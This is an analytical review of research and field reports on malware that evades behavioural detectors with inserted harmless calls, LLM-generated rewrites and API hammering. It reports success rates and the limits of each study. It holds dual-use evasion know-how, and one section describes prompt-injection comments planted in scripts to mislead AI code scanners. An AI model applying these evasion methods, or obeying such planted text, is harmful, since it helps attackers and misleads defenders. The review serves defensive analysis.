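| Limit on added calls | Call types available to the program | Fitted to the longest trace | Fitted to all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Very few (about 6 to 9) | 99% (72 of 73 runs) | 89% (80 of 90) |
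| 5% | Any number | 60% (249 of 416) | 87% (629 of 723) |
| 20% | Any number | 57% (455 of 800) | 75% (837 of 1,120) |
| 120% | Any number | 57% (806 of 1,414) | 65% (1,018 of 1,571) |

The 99% result comes from 73 runs under the narrowest conditions. With a limit of 20% and no restriction to programs with few available calls, the rates were 57% and 75%, compared with 97% for edited traces at the same limit.

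Differences between runs explain much of this gap. Suppose a program contacts a server, downloads a file and starts it. In the recorded run, the server answers at once, and the attacker inserts harmless calls between the download and the start, where they lower the score most. On the next run, the server is slow, so the program tries to connect twenty times. The harmless calls may still run, but different calls now surround the download, and it may fall into a different window. Inserted calls that broke up a suspicious pattern in the first trace may therefore have no effect on the score in the second.

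Fitting the added calls to several traces reduces this problem because it favours changes that work in more than one set of circumstances, and it helped in nearly every condition. Digregorio and colleagues argue that adding more calls makes an attack more fragile, since more of them can end up in the wrong place. This would explain why success fell as the limit rose. But a higher limit also brings in programs that need more added calls, and these may be harder to hide.

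The percentages also cover only programs for which the method had first found a solution within the overhead limit using the available calls, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all malware that would escape detection. At five runs each, the largest test covers little more than 300 programs, compared with 2,708 in the feature-space test on the same collection.

Even with a 75% chance of evading the detector on each run, malware that reached ten computers would evade it on all of them only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), if the runs were independent. The failures probably cluster in certain programs, so some malware would evade detection much more often than this and some much less. A vendor that catches the file once can also block its hash for other customers.

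### Whether the malware still worked

Digregorio and colleagues report that the changed malware preserved its original behaviour in 89% of cases, while Rosenberg and colleagues had reported 100%. The two figures come from different tests. Digregorio and colleagues identified the calls, including their parameters, that occurred in all five runs of the original, then checked whether each occurred in at least one run of the changed version.

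They consider 89% a lower bound, because some calls may have been missing due to ordinary variation. But the test is lenient in that it ignores the order of the calls and accepts a call that occurs in only one of five runs, so a program could pass it and still fail to reach its goal on most computers. Neither study directly measured how often the malware achieved what its author wanted, which would be more relevant to a defender.

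### An attacker who doesn't know the detector

Digregorio and colleagues also tested the rebuilt malware on a second detector, which the attacker had never seen. This detector considered each call's arguments, while the attack chose calls only by name. Between 47% and 63% of the runs evaded it, depending on the threshold and on how the attacker had prepared.

Those thresholds were far too low for a product. The detector's designers recommend a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but at that setting it could not reliably identify the original malware, which left few detections for an attack to evade. Digregorio and colleagues lowered the threshold until the detector caught at least 96% of the malware, but it then also flagged between 10% and 32.5% of benign programs. The experiment shows that an attack can carry over from one detector to another with a different design, but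 it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against a usable detector. It also shows that a detector can fail on new malware even without decoys.

### Insertions that form valid sequences

Calls chosen at random or mathematically may make no sense as a program, such as reading a file after closing it. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by inserting fragments that occur often in benign software and keeping their calls in a workable order. A model selected the fragments using reinforcement learning, improving its choices through trial and reward. The attacker had the malware's source code and trained a substitute detector on the real detector's verdicts.

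The experiments tested four types of detector: an LSTM network, a transformer, a convolutional network and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal records and flags those it reconstructs poorly. The data were Linux system calls from ADFA-LD, a public collection from 2013, and API calls from Android apps dating from 2010 to 2019. The attack succeeded 67.5% of the time on average on one dataset and 59.3% on the other. It lengthened the Linux sequences by 18.5% and the Android ones by 21.1%.

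These rates are well below the 97% that Digregorio and colleagues reached at a similar overhead. The requirement for valid sequences may explain part of the gap, but the attacker also knew less, and the detectors and data differed. Tan and colleagues divided the records into fixed-length windows, so a success may mean only that one window looked benign, not that the whole program evaded detection.

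For comparison, they ran the 2018 method of Rosenberg and colleagues, which inserts calls at random positions. Its average success rate was 16.7% on the Linux data, although Rosenberg and colleagues had reported 88% against their own LSTM detector. A success rate therefore means little without details of the detector and data used. The gap may also exist partly because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

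Tan and colleagues then modified 80 publicly available demonstration exploits for Linux. All 80 compiled and got past the classifiers. This is good evidence that the calls can be inserted into real programs, but the exploits may be unusually easy cases. The one they describe in detail made only seven system calls, and the attack added four, an overhead of 57%. They don't report how many of the modified exploits still achieved their purpose.

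*GAME-RL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to create malware that evades detectors based on API calls. It treats inserting extra calls as a practical way to change the sequence the detector receives, so work on this form of evasion has continued long after the first attacks on recurrent networks.

### From academic detectors to commercial products

None of these API-trace experiments tested a commercial behavioural detector. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to but found no trial version, because vendors sell these products to large organisations and supervise the installation. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of security products, didn't offer those products' behavioural models either. It does allow tests of static detection, which doesn't use API traces. In *Learning to Look Benign*, adding imported functions roughly halved the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged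 a file.

Tan and colleagues told several security companies about their findings. One of them, Antiy, acknowledged the problem and began looking for similar weaknesses in its products. This suggests the company took the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often its products would fail.

The age of the sandboxes affects the evasion rates more than the basic mechanism. Inserted calls can hide a pattern from a recurrent network that depends on call order, whatever the version of Windows. But new malware and benign software make different calls, so a detector trained on them will have different weak points. Rosenberg and colleagues' convolutional network failed as often as their LSTM, so the weakness isn't confined to recurrent networks.

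A more serious difference is that many endpoint products record far less detail than a sandbox. Many of the additions that worked in these experiments would have no effect on a product that doesn't record them. An attacker would have to use more visible actions, such as creating files, which might be slower and easier to notice. But less detailed records also give the detector less evidence of harm.

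Digregorio and colleagues ran their malware on 35 virtual machines with the same operating system and scripted user input, and still found enough variation to weaken the attack. Users' computers vary more than a sandbox does because they have different software, files and network connections. Inserted calls fitted to a few sandbox runs would probably fail more often on those computers, unless the attacker could collect traces from similar machines.

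It's less clear how the much stricter thresholds of commercial products would affect these attacks. Rosenberg and colleagues, whose detectors had false-positive rates of 0.5% to 1%, argue that a stricter setting would help the attacker because the detector would catch less malware even without the attack. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the malware it still caught would be the malware it was most confident about, which is harder to hide. Both effects are plausible, and the existing data can't separate them. In the test on the unfamiliar detector, additions fitted to all traces succeeded in 51% of runs at the loosest threshold, 63% at a middle one and 58% at the strictest. The last figure comes from only 57 runs, so chance could have shifted it by more than ten percentage points.

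## Experiments in which generative models write or choose the decoys

In the experiments described so far, a search procedure or a small purpose-built network chose the harmless calls. A language model could choose them instead, and several research groups have recently used one to write or choose material that makes malware look different. Some of their success rates are as high as those for inserted calls, but most measure something other than the effect of inserting calls. To tell whether a result applies to decoys in a behavioural trace, a reader has to check whether the researchers used a language model, whether the added material ran, and whether the detector examined the file or the trace.

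Some groups had a model write or rewrite whole programs. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), Akil, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the source code of existing malware. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues had an AI coding tool write several versions of one malicious script. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), by Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, measures how much such code varies and what it costs. *Training Specialist Models*, a 2025 post by the security-testing firm Outflank, describes a small model trained to write malware that a commercial endpoint product would miss.

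Other studies kept the malware and added features typical of benign software. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) used two language models to choose the features for Android apps. *When GANs meet LLMs* (Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin) used one network to choose functions and a coding assistant to write them. *LLM-Guided Adversarial Executable Malware Generation* (Kamol, Hong and colleagues) used a language model to turn desired features into real files. *Learning to Look Benign* took a similar approach, but its generator is not a language model.

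| Study | Language model used? | Did the added material run? | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akil and colleagues | Yes | Rewritten code ran, but nobody tested decoys separately | Static |
| Dondapati and colleagues | Yes, to write the code | No | Static |
| Kamol and colleagues | Yes | Probably not, since the changes added data and sections to the file | Static |
| Lan and Nait-Abdesselam | Yes | No, they edited only lists of features | Static |
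| *Learning to Look Benign* | No | No | Static |
| Roedig and colleagues | Yes | The scripts ran, but contained no executed decoys | Static rules and behavioural rules |
| Hortea and colleagues | Yes | The code ran in tests, but contained no executed decoys | Static |
| Outflank | Yes | Whole programs ran, but nobody tested decoys separately | Commercial product that combines several methods |

No study in the table combines a language model, executed decoys and a behavioural detector that learns from data.

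### Rewriting whole programs

Akil and colleagues started with ten Windows malware programs whose source code was public. An openly available model with 22 billion parameters rewrote them one function at a time, in six styles, and one of the researchers repaired any code that would not compile. This produced 618 variants and took less than 14 hours of manual work. The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal and a similar service, Hybrid Analysis. The engines on both services mostly judge files without running them.

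The rewrites typically reduced the share of antivirus engines that flagged a program by 10 to 15 percentage points. For example, 83% of VirusTotal's engines flagged the original version of one program that steals payment-card data, compared with an average of 72% for its variants. Detection of the simplest program fell by 31 points, while detection of two others barely changed. Most vendors would therefore still have caught most of the variants. The variants are also not fully independent, because each one kept the earlier rewrites and added another, so neighbouring variants may differ by a single function.

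The study's best-known figure, a success rate of up to 91% against a learned detector, comes from a single combination of program and rewriting style. Akil and colleagues tested three such detectors, each with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two of them flagged none of the ten original programs, so there was nothing to evade. The third flagged four, which gave 24 combinations with the six rewriting styles. No variant escaped in 15 of these, and 91% was the highest success rate among the other nine.

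It came from ransomware whose variants often behaved differently from the original. Only 30% of the variants that fewer VirusTotal engines flagged still behaved like the original by the researchers' own measure. Some of the variants that escaped the learned detector may therefore no longer have worked as ransomware.

One of the six styles resembled decoy code because it added redundant functions and branches that rarely run, along with other forms of obfuscation. It misled the learned detector for only one of the four programs, and in only a third of that program's variants. On Hybrid Analysis, it raised detection of another program from 27% to 41%, possibly because the model had added a well-known trick for resisting analysis. Styles that restructured the working code lowered detection more consistently. The experiment is fairly good evidence that language models can disguise a file, but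 weak evidence that filler code is responsible.

To check whether a variant still worked, Akil and colleagues recorded its API calls in a sandbox. The variant passed if at least 96% of the original malware's calls appeared in their original order. Extra calls did not count against it, so a variant could make 500 calls and still pass if it kept 96 of the original's 100 in order. The resulting traces came from working malware that a language model had rewritten, and some may have contained many added calls. The researchers used the traces only for this check and never gave them to a behavioural detector.

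### From a list of features to a working file

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested detectors that use static features of Android apps, such as requested permissions, API names and network addresses. They changed only the lists of features, not the apps themselves. One language model added a feature to the list describing a malicious app. A second model, which was not shown what the first had added, classified the list as malicious or benign and explained why. The first model then used the explanation to choose again. Once the second model classified the list as benign, the researchers passed it to the real detector. The attack had a success rate of up to 97%.

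This took an average of about three attempts per app. Before the attack, the three detectors caught about 97% of the malware, with false-positive rates of 2% to 3.4%. The attacker did not query them during the search, so the language models' general knowledge of benign apps was close enough to what the detectors had learned. This helps an attacker who can't test against the target. However, an earlier method without a language model achieved 91% to 93% on the same detectors, so the improvement was only a few percentage points.

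Lan and Nait-Abdesselam also retrained the detectors with 200 of the altered lists, correctly labelled as malicious. This cut the attack's success rate by more than 30% on average, but the attack still worked more than 60% of the time against the most vulnerable detector. Since they didn't build any modified apps, the experiment can't show how many of the altered lists an attacker could turn into working malware.

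Kamol and colleagues measured how much less often attacks succeed once the edited features are built into real files. They tested 10,000 Windows malware files against EMBER, a static detector that is a common benchmark. When they edited only the features, 87.2% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 55.1% when they built real files with those features, with a language model's help, and extracted the features again.

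Part of the reason is that features of a real file depend on each other. Adding text of the kind found in ordinary software, for example, also makes the file larger and changes its mix of bytes, and the detector may use both. An attacker who edits only a list of feature values can change one number and leave the others alone. All 100 files that Kamol and colleagues ran in a sandbox executed, but that is an easier test than whether they still did what the malware's author wanted.

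Dondapati and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they generated decoy code. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network proposes changes while another learns to imitate the detector. The first network chose function names that would make a program look benign, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote code that used those names. The decoy code never ran, and the detectors were static models that read function names.

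When the network could change the feature lists freely, it evaded its imitation detectors more than 97% of the time. Real code was much less effective against them. Adding the suggested functions raised evasion by 13% to 16% after one round and by 15% to 22% after three. Dondapati and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the coding assistant, which often failed to write code that compiled. Depending on the network, 60% to 99% of the programs lacked at least one suggested function. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Today's models write working code far more reliably, so this problem has probably shrunk. In a separate test, the method changed only the outer program that carried the malware, and it evaded another static detector 88% of the time after one round and 99% after ten.

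Hiding suspicious function names was more effective than adding benign ones, and raised evasion by 21% to 54%. Hiding names would be of little use against a behavioural detector, because a function whose name is missing from the file still leaves a record when the program calls it, provided the sensors log that call.

The effect on commercial antivirus engines was small on average. After two rounds, the average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a program fell from 48 to 47 with one network, 56 to 55 with another and 54 to 46 with the third. Results varied widely between programs. Between 37% and 55% showed no change, thousands escaped 20 or more additional engines, and others became easier to detect. An attacker who can generate thousands of variants needs only a few that evade detection, but has to find out which ones do, and uploading them to a public scanning service also gives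 them to antivirus vendors.

Retraining also helped against the malware that the coding assistant wrote without guidance. Six of the static detectors initially caught between 0% and 74% of it, and all six caught 100% after training on such malware. The assistant's programs were combinations of the same ten building blocks, which may have made them unusually easy to learn.

### Why a declared import is not an executed call

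*Learning to Look Benign* contains the clearest measurements of how much the choice of added functions matters. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data resembling a chosen category. For each malicious file, the network selected imported functions typical of one kind of benign software, such as office programs or security tools. It produced only a list of functions, not code.

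The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack. The table shows the share it still caught (its recall) after the same number of imports was added, chosen in three different ways.

| Imports added | Chosen at random | Most common in the target category | Chosen by the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 84% | 75% |
| 20 | 87% | 69% | 30% |
| 50 | 85% | 50% | 5% |

Twenty random imports had almost no effect, while twenty well-chosen ones cut the detector's recall to 30%. With 20 imports, the standard deviation between training runs was 18 percentage points, and each test used only about 100 malicious files, but the gaps between the columns are too large to be chance. The simulated attacker knew which features the detector used and had similar training data.

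Neither the 30% nor the 5% applies to behavioural detection, because a declared import is only an entry in a table inside the file. When Windows starts a program, it reads this table and makes the listed functions available, but the program does not have to call them. It can also call unlisted functions by looking them up while it runs.

Suppose a program's import table lists functions A, B and C. When the program runs, it calls A twice, looks up a fourth function, D, and calls D once. A static detector based on imports receives the set A, B, C. If the sensors record all of these functions, a behavioural detector receives the sequence A, A, D, plus whatever calls the lookup required. B and C add no calls to the trace, however benign they look, and D appears in the trace although it is not in the import table.

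A small exception occurs when B belongs to a library that the program would not otherwise need. Windows then has to load that library, and monitoring software such as Sysmon can record the load. The resulting trace contains a sign of the added import, but still no call to B.

The numbers of additions are not comparable either, because adding 20 imports changes 20 features, while 20 calls added to a trace might all be to one function.

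Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to ten real malware files, and the average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged them fell from 49 to 22. This shows that the changes worked on real files and on commercial engines that the network had not trained against. But the researchers had to rebuild part of each file to make room for the imports, and they did not test files rebuilt the same way with random imports. The rebuilding may have broken some signatures, so the benign-looking imports may not explain the whole drop. The researchers point out that run-time monitoring could still catch malware that gets past a static detector in this way.

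### New code with the same behaviour

Roedig and colleagues compared static and behavioural detection. They asked an AI coding tool for a Linux script that packs the contents of a folder and sends them to a server, a common step in data theft. They then had the tool alternate between writing or updating a rule to recognise the script's text and rewriting the script to escape that rule, until they had seven versions. Every new version escaped the static rules written for the earlier ones.

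Every script produced the same three events when the researchers ran it: the script started an archiving program, that program read the folder, and something opened a network connection. Falco, an open-source tool that raises alerts about events on running Linux systems, detected all seven versions with the same two rules, one for reading the folder and one for connecting to the server.

This experiment used only seven scripts, one task and one coding tool. The choice of rules favoured behavioural detection. The two Falco rules specified the exact folder and server address used in the test, so a match was almost certain. The researchers acknowledge that the static rules were narrow and that a human analyst would probably have written broader ones. They tested no benign programs, so they could not measure false positives.

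Roedig and colleagues tested neither executed decoys nor a detector that learns from data. Their scripts differed in how they carried out the theft, but none performed unrelated harmless actions to change the trace. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that rewriting a program doesn't remove the actions its task requires. But the versions used different programs to send the data, so a model that relied on process names would still have received different inputs.

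Decoys would not have affected these rules. A rule that responds to a single event still responds if the script does a thousand harmless things first, whereas a score averaged over the whole trace would fall. But such a rule works only for events that are rare in legitimate software. Backup programs also read folders and send their contents to servers, so a defender would want to check that the same program did both. Falco evaluates each event separately and can't do this without another tool. Roedig and colleagues note that malware could try to defeat such a check by reordering its steps, spreading them across processes or delaying them.

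### A test against a commercial product

Outflank tested a whole endpoint product instead of a single detection model. It used reinforcement learning, with an automatic check to score each answer, to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write loaders, small programs that start other harmful code. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, which cites Dark Reading, about 8% of the model's attempts evaded the product completely. The training took three months and cost about $1,500. Two leading general-purpose models each succeeded less than 1% of the time.

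Outflank wanted a program that worked and went undetected, and the model could change anything about the program to achieve that, so the 8% can't be read as the success rate of benign filler. If a successful loader performed harmless file operations before starting the harmful code, it might have escaped detection because of those operations, because its file contained no familiar pattern, or because it started the code in an unusual way. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test the same loader with and without the harmless operations. Using a full endpoint product makes the comparison harder to interpret, because any of its static, behavioural or cloud-based checks may have determined the result.

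An 8% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who generated 28 loaders would have about a 90% chance that at least one escaped detection (1 − 0.92²⁸), but would still have to identify it without alerting the vendor. The figures date from the summer of 2025. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, and vendors have had time to respond, so neither the 8% nor the comparison with other models is current.

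### What a language model could change

No published experiment appears to have run harmless activity written by a language model inside malware and scored the resulting traces with a behavioural detector. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) mentions only a handful of studies that apply language models to run-time behaviour, and the examples it describes concern detection. In one, GPT-4 writes an explanation of each API call, and a detector uses these explanations to interpret the trace. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam list behavioural features as future work, as does *Learning to Look Benign*. In the field, the decoy logic in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM has been linked only to evading static controls.

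No one has yet tested how decoy code written by a language model affects a behavioural detector's score, though existing studies give some idea of what it could change. The closest experiment is from 2018, when Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues found that benign-looking calls worked about twice as well as random ones. The network that supplied those calls imitated call sequences directly, whereas a language model would write program code that makes the calls when it runs.

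Cost is the easiest change to document. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a data-stealing program and used automatic tests to confirm that each version worked. A working version cost $0.41 on average, or $0.73 when the researchers told the model to make each version different from the previous ones. Filler should cost even less, because it has less to do. A language model saves little on simple dilution, since a program can repeat one harmless call thousands of times at no cost. It saves more effort when each added call needs valid inputs and must not disturb the rest of the program, which earlier researchers had to arrange by hand.

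Giving each copy of a program different filler could weaken defences that rely on having seen the same code before. Blocking the hash of one copy does not stop the next, and a defender who has learned to ignore one set of decoys may not recognise another. But generated code can vary less than it seems to. When Hortea and colleagues told the model to avoid its earlier solutions, the versions differed so much that software for grouping similar code failed to group most of them. A single static signature still matched every version, because the model had left the connections between the program's parts unchanged. The researchers did not study behavioural evasion, but filler from one model might also contain recurring patterns that a defender could learn.

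Plausibility may be the most important change and is the hardest to judge. A language model can write a complete harmless task whose calls come in a sensible order with sensible arguments. This could help against detectors that check arguments or context, but it would not necessarily lower a score by much, because the patterns a detector associates with benign software can differ from what looks plausible to a person. *Learning to Look Benign* found that the imports most common in a benign category, though plausible by ordinary standards, hid far less malware than imports chosen with a model of the detector. Digregorio and colleagues found a similar gap between random and guided insertion into traces.

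A language model that writes filler without feedback has no reliable way to close that gap. Its filler would probably work better than random calls against some detectors but not others. With feedback, the model could improve, as Outflank's did when its training rewarded whole programs that escaped detection. The danger from AI-written decoys therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can test them against the products they want to evade.

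The security company Sophos found an attacker's collection of tools, some of them partly AI-generated, that included a laboratory for developing malware and testing it repeatedly against three vendors' endpoint products. Anyone with such a laboratory could privately measure the effect of generated decoys before a researcher publishes the same experiment.

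## What has been seen in real malware and on real computers

Attackers have used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, the two malware families with AI-generated decoy code, against Ukrainian organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the decoy code in both. This is good evidence that attackers now use such code, and the code gives some idea of their intentions. To judge whether it works, an investigator would also need to know how often security products detect the same malware without it.

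### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM

Victims receive CANFAIL by e-mail. Security Affairs' *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine* quotes an earlier account by Google, in which the message links to an archive on Google Drive. The archive contains a script, often with a double file extension that makes it look like a PDF. When the victim opens it, obfuscated JavaScript starts a PowerShell script, which downloads and runs another program, usually one that exists only in memory. Meanwhile, the victim sees a fake error message.

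Google's analysts found comments throughout CANFAIL's source code that describe blocks of it as unused. They concluded that a language model had written the comments and that the attacker had probably asked it for large amounts of inert code, possibly to hide the malicious part. The comments leave little doubt that the blocks are filler, but Google inferred what the attacker asked for and why.

LONGSTREAM mainly downloads other malware. Google found that it also contains coherent but inactive code for unrelated administrative tasks, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving status. A downloader has no obvious reason to include 32 of these checks, so they are most likely camouflage. The evidence that a language model wrote this code is weaker than for CANFAIL, because Google cites the code's volume and repetitiveness rather than comments like those in CANFAIL.

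If the blocks are inactive, as Google describes them, none of the 32 instances adds a call to a trace. Google also writes that the repeated query fills the script with "activity that can appear benign", which could mean that some of the instances run. Even then, many endpoint products would probably not record the query, because it only reads a setting. Sysmon, for example, logs registry changes but not reads.

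On a product that did record the calls, 32 copies of one harmless call would be a crude decoy. Digregorio and colleagues needed about as many calls, but they used a guided method to choose each one to suit the detector.

Google gives no detection rate for either family. Even with its filler code, CANFAIL still has to start PowerShell from a script and download its next stage. Sysmon can record both steps. But administrators also use PowerShell to download files, so a security product may record the whole chain of events and still not raise an alarm.

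Google's report lists two more malware families, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, that request code from Google's Gemini model to help them evade detection. HONESTCUE requests ways to disguise a script so it no longer matches static signatures. Both families change the malware's own code instead of surrounding it with harmless activity. Google describes much of this work as experimental.

Google sells threat intelligence and security products, so it benefits when customers take new threats seriously. But its observations about the two decoy families are fairly specific, and other analysts with the same samples could check them.

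### A million harmless calls without a language model

Attackers were making harmless API calls in bulk before they had language models to write them. The clearest examples are of API hammering, a delaying technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. In Unit 42's *There Is More Than One Way to Sleep*, analysts used a debugger to count the calls one Zloader sample made before it injected its payload.

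| Harmless file operation | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Opening or creating a file | 559,771 |
| Writing to a file | 280,921 |
| Reading from a file | 278,850 |
| Looking up a file's attributes | 113,389 |
| Total | 1,232,931 |

The sample opened files as many times as it read and wrote them combined, so it presumably opened a file before each read or write. The calls therefore made sense as ordinary file handling, although no language model had planned them.

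BazarLoader, another family that Unit 42 analysed, became less predictable over time. An older version called a text-printing function exactly 1,550 times. A newer one accesses registry keys in a loop. The keys and the number of repetitions depend on the contents of a Windows system file, so they differ between computers with different Windows versions or updates. A rule that matched a fixed number of calls would catch the older version but not the newer one.

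Both families used these calls to outlast a sandbox. Sandboxes have to process many files, so they can't run each one for long. Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, stopped each program after two minutes. If the harmless calls take up all of that time, the trace contains no harmful activity for even a perfect behavioural detector to find. An endpoint product keeps monitoring after two minutes, so it may still detect the payload when it runs.

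API hammering could also mislead a detector that analyses the full run, though Unit 42 did not test this. Before its payload starts, Zloader makes about twelve times as many calls as the longest trace limit Merilehto tried, which was 100,000 calls. These calls would also dilute a score averaged over the whole trace, but would not change the score of the most suspicious window.

Such a large volume of calls can reveal the malware. Unit 42 reports that WildFire, the sandbox service of its parent company Palo Alto Networks, now detects API hammering by Zloader, BazarLoader and other families. Unit 42's post promotes WildFire and gives no false-positive rate. A backup program may also open hundreds of thousands of files, so a rule based only on the number of calls could cause many false alarms.

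### Text that targets AI analysts

Some attackers now add text to mislead language models that read suspicious code. The security company ESET found an example in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, placed in a comment that has no effect when the script runs. The group apparently hoped that an AI code scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

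Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examines this kind of text in 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco's Talos research group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. In tests, the most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

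That 35% doesn't apply to behavioural classifiers. A language model may mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction, but a classifier that scores recorded actions never receives the sentence, and one that takes script text as input treats the words only as features. Harmless file reads might change a behavioural score, but they give an AI analyst no instruction to follow.

The two kinds of decoy can look alike in a script. CANFAIL's comments are also text that an AI analyst can read, but they would probably help the analyst because they identify the unused blocks.

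### Whether products still caught AI-related malware

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on detection. The researchers collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from customers' computers. Only 12 had appeared there, and all 12 had triggered alerts. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

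Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, and that existing behavioural detection, sandboxes and endpoint analytics still work. This is probably right for the 12 samples, but it is weak evidence about decoys. The five families that Unit 42 describes on customers' computers don't include CANFAIL or LONGSTREAM, and Unit 42 doesn't report decoy activity in any of them. The most common, FunkSec ransomware, tries to switch off Windows Defender rather than look harmless. The endpoint records also end in June 2025, eleven months before Google's report on decoy code.

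Twelve samples are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. If the samples were independent, a product that misses one in five such samples would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). They were not independent, because FunkSec accounts for seven of the 12 according to the survey's text, or eight according to its list of file hashes.

The sample is also biased towards malware that is easy to recognise. Unit 42 built its collection from sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research, so the 405 files could not include malware that nobody had noticed.

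An alert doesn't show which part of the product caught the malware either. The sample that reached the most customers posed as a recipe-finding application called Recipe Lister, appearing in more than 50 organisations and triggering over 9,600 alerts. Its valid digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it. The product then detected that the signer was rare within the organisation and that the file's contents were almost random, a sign of compression or encryption. It finally blocked the file because of a sandbox verdict.

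Unit 42 calls the two intermediate signals behavioural analytics, but both describe the file rather than what it did. Harmless activity would not change either signal, which makes them useful here but also means they are no evidence that a model scoring traces would have caught the malware.

Palo Alto Networks sells the products that Unit 42's survey covers and recommends, so Unit 42 has a reason to emphasise that those products blocked everything. The survey also found that most AI-related malware never reached customers, which is a more surprising finding from a company that sells protection against it. However, this finding covers only Palo Alto Networks' customers.

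Reports from later in 2026 concentrate on AI agents that carry out attacks. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. The November edition describes attackers moving on to frameworks in which several agents work together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also presents the November findings and promotes Google's own AI defence product.

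Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces in intrusions that Unit 42 tracked. Standard tools also appear in legitimate work, so some of the activity that a behavioural detector monitors during an attack can look ordinary even without deliberate decoys. We can't tell from these intrusions whether adding decoys would have hidden the traces.

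### Detection on real computers without decoys

Vendors' case reports rarely show how much malware their products miss. To measure this, researchers need traces from malicious programs that a product failed to recognise at the time. Kaya and colleagues had about one million traces that a commercial vendor recorded from 26,000 programs on users' computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The vendor didn't know then which programs were malicious, but Kaya and colleagues later identified about 900 of the 26,000 as malware with the help of VirusTotal.

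They also gathered traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes. To make the formats comparable, they kept only the kinds of action that all the sources recorded, such as creating a file or starting a process. They trained the models on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones, as a vendor would have to.

Kaya and colleagues compared three types of model: a network that used counts of short sequences, a hybrid of convolution and attention, and a transformer. A program could have hundreds of traces, so they picked one at random from each program's first day, calculated the detection rate, and averaged it over 100 such draws. The table gives the approximate share of malware that the best type of model caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

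| Training traces | Test traces | Standard training | With Kaya and colleagues' remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | – |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% | 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% | 52% |

The test set from real computers contained about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the sandbox-trained model detected 17% of the malicious programs, so it raised more false alarms (about 80) than correct ones (about 70). Training on traces from real computers increased detections to about 200, with the same number of false alarms.

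Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Kaya and colleagues used the test results to choose the 20 best versions of each model and then averaged their scores. They did this because so little endpoint malware was available. When they instead chose versions by their performance in one of the sandboxes, the models caught 95% of the malware in that sandbox, 61% in the other sandbox and only 11% on real computers. A developer with only one sandbox could therefore get an excellent test result for a detector that catches little malware on users' machines.

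After endpoint training, the network that used counts of short sequences did best on real computers, though it was not the most complex model. It caught 49.5% of the malware, compared with 43.5% for the hybrid and 42.8% for the transformer.

### Why sandbox results don't carry over

The largest cause was that the programs left for the behavioural detector after earlier checks are difficult to classify. Kaya and colleagues imitated this filtering by giving the sandbox test set the same mix of malware families as the endpoint test set. Detection fell from 93% to 63%, although the model and the sandbox were unchanged.

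Much of the malware that was hard to detect belonged to no known family. Programs with no known family made up 24% of the malware on real computers but only 5% of the malware in the sandbox collection. The model trained on endpoint data caught 24% of these programs, compared with 57% of the other malware.

The benign programs were also hard to classify. Almost 8% of those in the endpoint test set came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were Windows Defender updates. Like malware, the updates make sensitive changes to a computer. The endpoint-trained model gave them an average score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for benign programs. To avoid flagging such software, defenders have to raise the detection threshold, which makes decoys more effective.

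Many earlier studies discarded the difficult cases, programs on which antivirus engines disagree. Without these programs, the endpoint-trained model would have appeared to catch 67% of the malware instead of 49.5%. A vendor can't discard them, because its customers run these programs.

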